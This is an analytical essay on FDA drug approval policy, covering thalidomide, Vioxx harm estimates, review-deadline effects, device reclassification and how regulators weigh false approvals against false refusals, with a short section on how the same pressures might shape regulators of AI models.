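Hooper and Henderson argue that Congress used thalidomide to pass a law that had almost nothing to do with it. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since 1938. The 1962 law mainly added a requirement to prove effectiveness, and thalidomide was an effective sedative. They quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who thought the drug would have passed even under the new rules. The strain of rodent that could have revealed the damage was not in common use, and an average application of the time might have included too few affected births for anyone to notice.

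The argument about effectiveness is sound. Kelsey also kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, so the case is evidence for approval power in general rather than for the stricter version that Congress adopted afterwards. But Hooper and Henderson leave out the 1962 law's controls on drug trials. The ten births in Seidman's count came from the loosely supervised testing that the old law allowed, and the new rules would have made the most difference there.

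The claim about rare side effects also needs qualifying. Ten affected births among 20,000 patients is one in 2,000, so a modern trial of 3,000 patients with the same mix of people would have about a 78% chance of including at least one. A single case might not have been enough to condemn the drug, but the deformity was so rare that it would have stood out if anyone had been recording pregnancy outcomes. The American testing produced ten cases, yet the harm was discovered in Germany and Australia. Better records might have revealed it sooner. But researchers usually exclude pregnant women from trials today, so a careful modern trial might have included no cases.

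Animal tests might have helped. Rats and mice are fairly resistant to thalidomide, but in 1962 researchers produced the deformities in rabbits. The new law did not say which species to use, so even if it had been in force in 1960, a company might not have tested the drug on rabbits.

Hooper and Henderson also report a former colleague's recollection that the delay arose because Kelsey had mislaid part of the application and kept asking for more data to hide the loss. This is hard to believe. In the story, Kelsey moves to a drug company after her career at the FDA, but she worked at the agency until 2005, when she was 90. She also had grounds for concern. In early 1961 she read a British report that thalidomide damaged the nerves in some patients' hands and feet, and in May she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

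Still, she did not know about the deformities, and she might eventually have run out of reasons to refuse. Americans were protected mostly because the delay gave the harm time to show up elsewhere. As Hooper and Henderson point out, an agency that cares only about avoiding dangerous drugs can always wait while patients in other countries take the risk. They do not mention that this would fail if every country waited.

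An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that if "thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today". The FDA later approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood and bone marrow, in 2006, with strict precautions against use in pregnancy. Annual US sales of Revlimid, a close relative, peaked at $12.9 billion. Keeping thalidomide from pregnant women with morning sickness was right, but a permanent ban on all uses would have been a false refusal.

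### Old drugs that did not work

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had already cleared on safety alone. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up expert panels to review the evidence that drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962 worked, and then made its own decisions. By 1984 the FDA had covered 3,443 products and found 2,225 effective and 1,051 (nearly a third) ineffective, with 167 still undecided.

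The share of products that failed the official review is far higher than the share of under 10% that Peltzman found in expert ratings of new drugs. The two figures measure different things. Peltzman looked at drugs with new active compounds, whereas the official review also covered many copies and mixtures of older ones. A product could also fail for lack of good evidence, even if no one had shown it was useless. One of the best-known failures was Panalba, which combined two antibiotics. The experts saw no advantage over using one of the antibiotics alone, and the other could cause serious allergic reactions. Panalba's manufacturer fought the withdrawal in court.

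The review nevertheless casts doubt on Hooper and Henderson's view that doctors can find out for themselves which drugs work. They consider the FDA's proof-of-effectiveness requirement unnecessary because doctors and patients test drugs every day, and a patient can learn whether a drug suits them only by trying it. They point out that more than one in five outpatient prescriptions are for uses the FDA has not approved. Some of these uses turned out very well. Doctors noticed that a prostate drug regrew hair, and urologists successfully treated bladder cancer with a tuberculosis vaccine.

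But some of the products that failed the official review had been in use for more than twenty years, and doctors were often still prescribing them. It is difficult to tell from a few patients whether a drug works, since many people get better anyway, and it can be even harder to notice that a drug is causing harm. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to many heart-attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a controlled trial reported in 1989 found that patients taking them were more than twice as likely to die as patients taking a placebo.

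### Why prevented harm is hard to count

Seidman points out that nobody knows how many disasters there would have been without the 1962 law. Disasters are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to show much, and a drug that never reaches patients leaves no injuries to count.

FDA refusals are also a poor guide to what the approval requirement stops, because companies drop many bad drugs before the agency sees them. Some fail in trials that the company would not have run without the law, and others never enter trials because the company expects them to fail. Suppose companies have 100 possible drugs, 10 of them harmful. Because of the approval requirement, they abandon eight of the harmful drugs and 20 of the good ones, and submit the other 72. The FDA then refuses one of the two remaining harmful drugs and approves everything else. Its records would show one correct refusal and no mistaken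 ones, although the system stopped nine harmful drugs and patients lost 20 good ones.

Critics and defenders of the FDA are therefore both right that its visible decisions understate the effect each cares about. Hooper has attended meetings where companies decide whether to drop a drug, and has recommended stopping work on drugs for brain cancer, ovarian cancer and haemophilia. He and Henderson treat such decisions as a loss to patients, and some of them surely are. But companies also abandon useless and dangerous drugs in these meetings, and outsiders rarely learn enough about a dropped drug to tell whether it would have helped patients.

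Hooper and Henderson also say that they know of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than around 1960. The lack of such a study after sixty years is some evidence that drugs have not become safer, but it is weaker than it sounds because nobody kept good records of drug injuries in 1960, and many modern drugs treat diseases that had no treatment then. Hooper and Henderson add that companies already have strong reasons to avoid dangerous drugs, citing the lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx that nearly ruined its manufacturer, Merck. Yet Merck sold Vioxx for more than five years despite the threat of such lawsuits.

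### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. It treated arthritis and other pain, and caused less stomach bleeding than older painkillers. About 20 million Americans took it before Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004. A trial had shown that it nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes in people who took it for at least 18 months.

*Early Vioxx Alarms Alleged* (Los Angeles Times, 2004) reported on a November 2004 Senate hearing where witnesses described signs of trouble that had appeared before Vioxx was approved. In November 1996, Merck scientists predicted that patients on Vioxx would have more heart problems than patients on aspirin in a comparison trial. In 1999, an FDA medical officer noted that trial patients on Vioxx had about three times as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo, though the numbers were small. One expert told the senators that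 the FDA should have required larger studies before approving the drug. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, replied that the evidence had not been strong enough to raise alarms.

In a larger trial in 2000, called VIGOR, patients taking a high dose of Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. This was possible, because aspirin does so, and the trial had no placebo group that could have settled the matter. The FDA took about 18 months to agree on new wording for the label, and then put it under "precautions" rather than "warnings". David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the agency, told senators that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

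Graham had spent nearly three years studying patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. He found that, compared with a rival drug, Celebrex, Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death 3.7 times at a high dose and 1.5 times at a low one. To turn such a ratio into a national total, researchers use a simple formula:

extra cases = patient-years of use × normal yearly rate × (relative risk − 1).

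Suppose people use a drug for a million patient-years, and one in 100 of them would have a heart attack each year without it. A relative risk of 1.5 then means 5,000 extra heart attacks, a risk of 2 means 10,000, and a risk of 5 means 40,000. The choice of relative risk explains most of the disagreement about how many people Vioxx harmed.

Graham's first estimate came from an FDA memo, as reported in PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). He testified that this figure was extremely conservative and gave a higher range based on the risks in Merck's own trials. He and his colleagues later published a similar range in *The Lancet*. FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study* describes these as cases of serious coronary heart disease.

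| Estimate | Extra cases in the United States | Implied deaths |
|---|---|---|
| FDA memo, 2004 | 27,785 | About 8,000–11,000 if 30–40% died |
| Senate testimony, 2004 | 88,000–139,000 | About 26,000–56,000 if 30–40% died |
| *The Lancet*, 2005 | 88,000–140,000 | About 39,000–62,000 if 44% died |

In his testimony, Graham gave the 30–40% death rate for the higher range. Applying that rate to the memo's figures and multiplying out the ranges are both illustrations.

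At the hearing, Kweder objected that Graham's figures were "not real deaths" because he had calculated them statistically. But there is no other way to count them, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and no doctor can tell which patients would have had one anyway. A better objection is that the higher estimates depend partly on VIGOR, where naproxen may account for some of the difference. The lowest estimate still implies thousands of deaths, even though it compares Vioxx with Celebrex, a drug of the same class, and so leaves out any risk that the two share.

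Thalidomide caused a rare and obvious deformity, and doctors traced it to the drug within a few years. Vioxx may have killed far more people, but through a common disease that aroused no suspicion. A monitoring system that depends on doctors noticing something odd will find a rare deformity much sooner than extra cases of a common disease.

Graham also criticised the standard of proof after approval. Before approval, a company must show with 95% confidence that its drug works. Afterwards, in his account, officials treated the drug as safe until someone could show with 95% confidence that it was not, which may take a study too large to run. He compared this to leaving an umbrella at home when there is an 80% chance of rain. His description of the statistics is imprecise, because a 95% test does not give the probability that a drug is harmful. But using the same test at both stages does make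 a drug hard to approve and then hard to remove.

Approving Vioxx may not have been a mistake for every patient. Some patients at high risk of stomach bleeding and low risk of heart disease might have been better off with it. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 in favour of letting it return to the market with stronger warnings, but Merck never brought it back. The clearer failure is that millions of people with other options kept taking it for four years after the VIGOR trial.

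### How often the FDA approves harmful drugs

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017) found that 32% of the 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 had at least one later safety event, over a typical follow-up of nearly 12 years. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and 59 safety announcements (Brennan, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, 2017).

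The 32% is not a rate of false approval, because a drug with a new boxed warning usually still does more good than harm, and the warning helps doctors give it to the right patients. Withdrawals come closer to measuring mistaken approvals, and only about 1.4% of the drugs were withdrawn. But that figure misses harmful drugs that nobody has caught and safe drugs that don't help.

Cancer drugs with accelerated approval provide some evidence about the second group. The FDA grants this kind of approval on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, and expects the company to confirm the benefit later. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 52 new cancer drugs received it between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 later had some safety action, mostly added label warnings, but only two left the market because of safety problems. Eleven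 had their original accelerated approval withdrawn. Safety can explain at most two of those withdrawals, so most probably happened because the benefit failed to appear or the company gave up trying to prove it.

The FDA can also lag behind other countries in removing a harmful drug. Rezulin, a diabetes drug, could destroy the liver. Graham testified that it left the British market in December 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000, although safer diabetes drugs were available. He thought the continued sales had probably killed or severely injured thousands of Americans.

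### The user-fee law as a test of speed

If longer reviews catch more bad drugs, shortening them should make medicines less safe. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 provided a test of this. It let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs and use the money to hire staff. In return, the agency agreed to meet review deadlines.

According to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007), the FDA was supposed to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six by 1997. A second law in 1997 cut the standard period to ten months. If the agency missed its goals, it risked losing the user fees. Staff at its drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under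 Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues concluded that the gains from this change far exceeded the harm. They used drug sales to estimate that earlier access was worth $7–11 billion to drug companies and $7–20 billion to consumers. They converted the combined $14–31 billion into an equivalent 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound, because they had attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

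Both sides of this comparison have problems. The gain in years of life is the dollar gain, including company profits, divided by $100,000. It is not a count of patients who lived longer. The consumers' share alone is 70,000–200,000 years.

The estimate of harm is even more doubtful. Philipson and colleagues relied on side-effect reports sent to the FDA by patients, doctors and companies, so they attributed only 1,349 deaths to Vioxx. The FDA warns that such reports cannot show how often a side effect occurs, because most cases go unreported. Graham's *Lancet* figures imply at least 38,700 deaths. Philipson and colleagues counted 16.2 years of life lost per death. At that rate, Vioxx alone took about 627,000 years of life, 11 times their upper bound for all withdrawn drugs combined.

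However, the 1992 law can't be blamed for all of this. A slower FDA might still have approved Vioxx, because spending more months on the same application would not have produced a larger trial. If the law only brought the drug to market 14 months earlier, the amount by which the average review shortened between 1991 and 2001, its share of the harm is smaller. Vioxx was on sale for about 64 months, so at an even rate of use those 14 months account for about 137,000 of the 627,000 years, which is in the middle of the range for the consumers' gain. This is only an illustration, and the lower estimates of Vioxx deaths would make the law look much better. But it shows that one widely used drug can determine whether a decade of faster approvals looks like a success.

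### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reasoned that the FDA's incentives change sharply at a review deadline. In the eleventh month of a 12-month review, the agency has a strong reason to finish, but by the thirteenth month it has already missed the target and can take its time. If deadlines push the agency into hasty decisions, mistakes should be concentrated among drugs approved just before the deadline.

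The first step was to see whether approvals really did bunch up. For each month of the review, the researchers estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug that was still waiting:

approval rate in month t = drugs approved in month t ÷ drugs still under review at the start of month t.

Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports that between 1993 and 2004, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months afterwards. This pattern did not appear in the four decades before the law.

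In a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn then compared what happened to the drugs after approval. They reported that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a boxed warning, compared with 3% of the others. CTV News lists Vioxx and Rezulin among the drugs approved close to the deadline.

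The FDA disputed this. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, officials said they could not reproduce the numbers, and one of them, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, there would be few other drugs to compare them with. Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug centre, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one.

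Carpenter admitted errors, including four or five missing boxed warnings, but said the FDA's records had also left out some warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for approvals between 1993 and 2005.

| | Drugs approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Serious safety problems, original figures | 14% | 3% |
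| Serious safety problems, corrected figures | 15% | 5% |
| Number of drugs, corrected figures | 88 | 226 |

After the correction, the risk is three times as high near the deadline, rather than nearly five times. But the comparison depends on few cases. The percentages imply about 13 problem drugs in one group and 11 in the other, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 1.4 to 6.5. The effect is probably real but could be modest.

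Difficult applications might also take longer and so pile up near the deadline. The researchers checked and found that near-deadline drugs were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind or to have gone before an outside advisory panel. These checks help, but they don't measure how doubtful the reviewing officials found the evidence for each drug.

The later study by Downing and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. This is evidence against the idea that fast reviews are generally dangerous, though it doesn't show that a quick review makes a drug safer, since the FDA can presumably decide easy cases quickly. Together, the two studies suggest that the risk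 comes from forcing a decision on a difficult application by a fixed date. The extra staff may have made most reviews faster with little loss of safety.

### Medical devices under lighter review

The user-fee law changed how quickly the FDA reviewed drugs, but not what companies had to prove. With medical devices, researchers can also study the effect of changing that requirement. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, such as heart valves, generally have to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. Most Class II devices need only be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and most Class I devices need no review before sale. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class.

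The economist Parker Rogers used these moves to study the effects of approval costs. He compared device types that the FDA had moved down with similar types it had not, before and after each change. He looked at new inventions, the number of firms entering the market, the prices of medical procedures that used the devices, and reports of injuries and deaths. Comparing the two groups over time removes the effect of anything that changed for all devices at once, such as better electronics. This comparison is closer than the one between American and British drugs because both groups of devices are in the same country and under the same agency.

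Rogers found that lighter review led to more and better new devices, especially from small and inexperienced firms. More firms entered the market, and procedures became cheaper. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some types of device they fell. Rogers suggests that firms took more care because lighter regulation exposed them to more lawsuits. If so, liability protected device patients better than Seidman expected it to protect drug patients.

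These results are among the best evidence that a regulator can demand too much proof, but they apply most clearly to familiar products. The FDA did not choose device types at random, and it had usually seen years of experience with a type before easing its review. A new type of device has no such record, so lighter review could be much riskier for it. Injury reports also miss many cases, as they did with Vioxx, so a small increase in harm could have gone undetected.

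## Why regulators may fear one error more than the other

Many critics think the FDA demands too much proof for drugs, as it seems to have done for some familiar devices. They argue that officials lean towards refusal, even when patients would be better off with approval, because wrongly approving a drug can end an official's career, while wrongly refusing one usually goes unnoticed.

### The visibility argument

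When a drug injures people, they and their doctors can often trace the injury to it. Seidman points out that the victims' families can then testify in Congress and blame a particular decision. When the FDA holds back a good drug, patients who would have benefited suffer from a disease they already had. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of a sick boy whose parents and doctor may never have heard of the drug that would cure him. Politicians and journalists can punish officials only for harm that someone has noticed. Officials who want to protect their careers will therefore ask for more evidence than is best for patients as a whole.

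False refusals may also last longer than false approvals. A bad drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews until someone corrects the mistake. An agency can wrongly hold back a drug for years without much pressure to reconsider.

The argument is weaker when a drug's injuries look like ordinary illness, as they did with Vioxx. Fear of blame should make officials most careful about rare and striking injuries, even when other injuries kill more people.

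### What officials said about blame

Alexander Schmidt became FDA commissioner in 1973 and, according to the Ford Library, immediately faced congressional hearings about complaints from the agency's own staff. He said in 1974 that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that the agency had not tried to count them. But he said the agency could not find, in its entire history, "one instance where a Congressional hearing investigated the failure" to approve a new drug.

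Schmidt was defending the FDA against the charge that it approved drugs too readily, so he had reason to stress the pressure against approval. He overstated that pressure a little. Seidman notes that congressional interest may have helped win approval for L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. The Nelson hearings had also taken up the charge that the FDA delayed drugs in 1973, though mainly to refute it. In 1979, a House subcommittee took a statement from Wardell on the approval process.

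Other officials described the same fear. The U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974) records Crout, head of the drug bureau, saying that no responsible manager would want "his name attached permanently to some future drug disaster". In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) recall a course they taught to FDA officials in the early 1980s. When asked why they did not want to act on their best estimate of an uncertain risk, the officials most often answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide.

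Henry Miller, a doctor, worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994 and became one of its best-known critics. In the early 1980s he led the team reviewing human insulin made with genetically modified bacteria. By his account, the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after receiving the application, so the supervisor's fear delayed approval by about a month at most.

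These accounts make it hard to doubt that some officials feared blame for approvals, but they can't show how often that fear changed a decision. Caution can also have other motives. Schmidt told the senators that in difficult cases "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety", and he may simply have believed the law required this.

### Pressure to approve

A drug company knows what it loses when the FDA refuses its drug, and it has the money to complain. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate in 1974 that pressure from industry was a thousand times greater than pressure from consumer groups. Cohrssen and Miller (2016), in *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, argue instead that companies rarely complain much, because they don't want to antagonise the agency or alarm their investors.

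FDA reviewers could also come under pressure to approve drugs, and some had already suffered for recommending refusals when Schmidt was complaining that Congress pushed for them. In August 1974, ten employees and one former employee testified to the Senate. Senator Edward Kennedy summed up their testimony by saying that managers questioned their judgment only when they opposed a drug. Schmidt replied that disagreement naturally leads to more discussion, and Crout said that approvals and refusals went through the same checks. Seidman reports that an official investigation, published in 1977, found that managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline medical officers who were hostile to the industry. The managers themselves believed that the FDA should approve drugs more readily, and the investigation did not find that drug companies controlled the agency.

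The AIDS epidemic made the victims of delay visible. People with AIDS knew what they were dying of and which drugs were in trials, and they were well organised. On 11 October 1988 they held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. Henninger's *Drug Lag* reports that activists also smuggled unapproved drugs from Mexico and disrupted scientific conferences. The press, which had usually supported the FDA's caution, became more sympathetic to the patients. The protest probably wasn't the only cause of the change, since officials are unlikely to have designed a new process in two weeks, and the FDA had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in record time a year and a half earlier.

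Patients' families had a similar influence on the FDA's handling of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. The main study was small and compared the treated boys only with records of earlier patients. In April 2016 an FDA advisory panel voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the evidence was not well controlled. One of the seven said he thought the drug worked but that the FDA had asked too narrow a question. Families had campaigned hard for the drug, and the FDA granted it accelerated approval in September 2016, after Janet Woodcock overruled the agency's own reviewers, though Cohrssen and Miller present it as a drug the FDA wrongly withheld. Refusal would have been the safe choice if officials feared only false approvals.

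Cohrssen and Miller also give the example of Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug group and saw the harm of delay in his own family. He had a reputation for obstruction until his wife developed ovarian cancer in 2012. He then began to call himself a "regulatory advocate", and approval times fell. However, Congress created a faster route for promising drugs in the same year, so his wife's illness may not be why approval times fell.

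AIDS and Duchenne patients had a fatal disease, a particular drug to demand and an organisation to campaign for it. Nobody campaigns for a drug that no company developed, so regulators are likely to lean most towards refusal where the resulting losses are hardest to count.

### How errors depend on the firm

The visibility argument attributes regulators' errors to their fears. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, built a mathematical model in which errors also depend on which firms apply and when. The regulator in their model simply has a higher standard than the firm and doesn't worry about hearings.

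The firm has a product of uncertain quality, which it can judge better than the regulator can. It can run a test with a public result, apply for approval or give up. It has time for at most two tests. Each test costs *c* and an application costs *s*. If the regulator approves the product, the firm's payoff is the product's quality, and the regulator's payoff is that quality minus *k*. The regulator therefore approves only if it expects the quality to be at least *k*.

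Expected quality works like a success rate. A strong product starts with *m* successes in *n* trials, a weak one starts with *m* − 1, and each test adds another trial. For example, *m* could be 3, *n* could be 10 and *k* could be 0.32.

| Test results | Strong product | Weak product |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3/10 = 0.30 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| One success | 4/11 = 0.36 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| One success, one failure | 4/12 = 0.33 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
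| Two successes | 5/12 = 0.42 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

A strong product should be approved after one successful test, but a weak one needs two. The regulator sees the test results but doesn't know whether a product is strong or weak. If it approved every product with one success, all the firms with weak products would apply as soon as they had one. So when strong products are scarce, it randomly refuses some applications that have only one success, just often enough that a firm with a weak product gains nothing by applying early. The regulator therefore wrongly approves some products and wrongly refuses others, even though it is behaving rationally.

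In these cases, the chance of approval after a single successful test is

(*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2) − *c*(*n* + 1)/*m* + *s*(*n* + 1 − *m*)/*m*,

and the chance after a failure followed by a success is

(*n* + 2)/*m* × [*c*(*n* + 1)/(*m* − 1) + *s*].

When the testing cost, *c*, is higher, firms with weak products are more tempted to apply early, so the regulator has to refuse more early applications. But a firm that pays for another expensive test after a failure probably has a strong product, so the regulator can approve more late applications.

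More approvals bring more false approvals and fewer false refusals. Carpenter and Ting assume that large, experienced firms can test more cheaply. Large firms should therefore get more false approvals after short testing, and small firms more false refusals, with the pattern reversing after long testing.

Carpenter and Ting could check only the false approvals, because nobody knows which refused drugs were good. They looked at which of 1,071 approved drugs had later left the market in at least one other developed country. Among larger firms' drugs with long testing, those from more experienced firms were less likely to have left, as the model predicts, though experienced firms may simply run better long trials. The evidence on short testing was weaker. In a separate set of drugs, more experienced firms had more serious label changes after approval, but the result was statistically significant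 only in a group of 18 drugs. This modest support for the model is a reason not to treat every pattern of refusals as proof that officials are timid. Carpenter and Ting also cite earlier work by Carpenter, in which the FDA approved drugs sooner for diseases that involve longer hospital stays. This suggests that officials give some weight to the harm from delay.

### Aversion to unknown risks

Viscusi and Zeckhauser express the fear of false approval as a weight, *w*, on the deaths a drug causes. A drug that saves a share *i* of patients and kills a share *r* is worth approving if *i* exceeds *wr*. If *w* is 1.5, a drug that kills 10% of patients must save more than 15%. They would set *w* at 1, so that all deaths count equally.

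They also think that regulators are too wary of risks that are hard to measure. In one survey, 91 American state judges imagined that they ran a drug company and chose which of two equally useful drugs to sell. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but some scientists thought the risk was zero and others thought it could be as high as one in 50,000. Despite the old drug's higher expected risk, 57% of the judges chose it, mostly because they expected fewer lawsuits. This is indirect evidence about regulators, who do not face such lawsuits.

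Avoiding unknown risks also means losing a chance to learn. Suppose a patient needs treatment twice. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B has an unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so on average it also works half the time. Using A twice gives one success on average. If the patient starts with B and it works, the chance that it will work again rises to two-thirds. If it fails, the patient can switch to A. The expected number of successes is

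0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × (0 + 1/2) ≈ 1.08.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser conclude that when two risks are equal on average, the FDA should prefer the less certain one. With many future patients, the value of learning can be much larger than in this example. But the argument depends on being able to switch after a failure, which a regulator can do by withdrawing a drug.

### Would an AI regulator lean the same way?

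No regulator has a long record of approving frontier AI models, so any answer is an inference from other fields. The visibility argument could imply a bias towards approval. If a regulator holds back a finished model, the developer and the customers waiting for it know at once what they are losing. The loss is even plainer when the government has a model withdrawn after release, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But nobody can name the victims of a future catastrophe. Seidman saw that a bias towards visible victims can also lead to too little protection. For example, people will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little per life on mine safety.

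Fear of blame also has an upper limit. An official can lose their career over a mistake that kills a hundred people, and that loss is no greater if the mistake kills a million. If the harm comes many years later, the official may already have retired.

There are good reasons to doubt this inference. The FDA never approved thalidomide as a sedative, yet its officials feared another thalidomide some twenty years later. An AI accident with a few named victims, even in another country, could make AI regulators just as cautious long before any catastrophe. Uncertainty about AI risks could have the same effect. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that when industry and government disagree about a risk, people tend to believe the higher estimate, whichever side it comes from. Some losses from refusing a model would also be invisible. For example, patients would never know that researchers could have used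 the model to find a new medicine they needed.

Which error regulators fear more may depend on the kind of harm. Victims of fraud or bad medical advice from an AI model can testify, so officials may be too strict about those harms. Officials may be too lenient about the risk of a catastrophe because there are no victims to testify before it happens. The same agency could then hold back useful models over modest harms and still approve one that could cause a catastrophe.

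## Setting the approval threshold when the errors cost different amounts

To judge whether a regulator is too strict, we need some idea of where the approval threshold should be. According to decision theory, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so it differs from one product to another.

### The basic rule

Suppose that approving a product yields a benefit *B* if it is good and causes a loss *L* if it is harmful, while refusing it changes nothing. Let *p* be the probability that it is harmful. On average, approval then gains

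(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*,

which is positive when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If a drug would save 300 lives if it is good and take 100 if it is harmful, the threshold is a 75% chance of harm, so the regulator should sometimes approve a drug that is more likely than not to be harmful. If the harmful drug would take 900 lives, the threshold falls to 25%. A possible catastrophe could push it close to zero.

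Regulators cannot observe *p* directly. They start with some idea of how often products of this kind turn out to be harmful, and revise it when they see test results. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, turns the threshold on *p* into a threshold on the strength of the evidence. The regulator should approve when

(chance of this result from a good product) ÷ (chance of this result from a harmful one) > (*L*/*B*) × (odds of harm before the test).

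For example, let *L* be four times *B*. If the product was as likely to be harmful as good before the test, approval requires a result at least four times as likely to come from a good product as from a harmful one. If only one such product in ten is harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 9 and this likelihood ratio has to exceed just 4/9, so the regulator can approve even after a mildly discouraging result.

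The customary 2.5% standard in drug trials is the same for every disease and isn't adjusted for any of this. Kaivanto traces the convention to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1925 called one chance in twenty a convenient limit. A 5% test that is split evenly between surprisingly good and surprisingly bad results gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. Fisher's printed tables covered only a few levels, and researchers kept using them.

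### A model for drug trials

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates what the standard should be for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States. In its model, a drug either works, or is useless and has side effects, and half of the drugs that enter trials work. Researchers give the drug to *n* patients and a placebo or existing treatment to another *n*. They convert the difference between the two groups into a score, which averages 0 for a useless drug and *d* for one that works. Scores vary by chance around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1. The regulator approves the drug if its score is above a cut-off.

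The costs come from a large study of the burden of disease in 2010. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured how bad a disease is by

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people with the disease).

The study weights each year of disability on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). A year of mild anaemia counts as 0.005, and a year of untreated terminal cancer as 0.519. The severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo applied the same formula to injuries from medical treatment and got 0.07, which they used as the harm to each patient who takes a useless drug.

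They multiplied these weights by the number of patients with the disease and added costs that arise during the trial. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it in the trial suffer its side effects. If it works, each extra patient in the trial delays it for everyone, which adds 0.004% of the cost of refusing it altogether. For pancreatic cancer, with 22,670 patients and a trial of 1,027 patients per arm, the costs are roughly as follows, where a cost of 1 is equivalent to one death.

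| | Regulator refuses | Regulator approves | Added cost during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug is useless | 0 | 22,670 × 0.07 ≈ 1,590 | 1,027 × 0.07 ≈ 70 |
| Drug works | 22,670 × 0.71 ≈ 16,100 | 0 | 1,027 × 0.00004 × 16,100 ≈ 660 |

The last step is to choose the size of the trial and the cut-off together, so that the expected total cost is as low as possible. A larger trial separates useless drugs from working ones more clearly, but it takes longer and exposes more people to a drug that may be useless. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a working drug improves the average patient's result by one-eighth of the standard deviation between patients, which gives

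*d* = (1/8) × √(*n*/2).

For a trial of a given size, the best cut-off is

*d*/2 − ln(severity/0.07)/*d*.

If the two errors are equally bad, the second term is zero and the cut-off is halfway between the two average scores. If refusing a working drug is worse, the second term lowers the cut-off.

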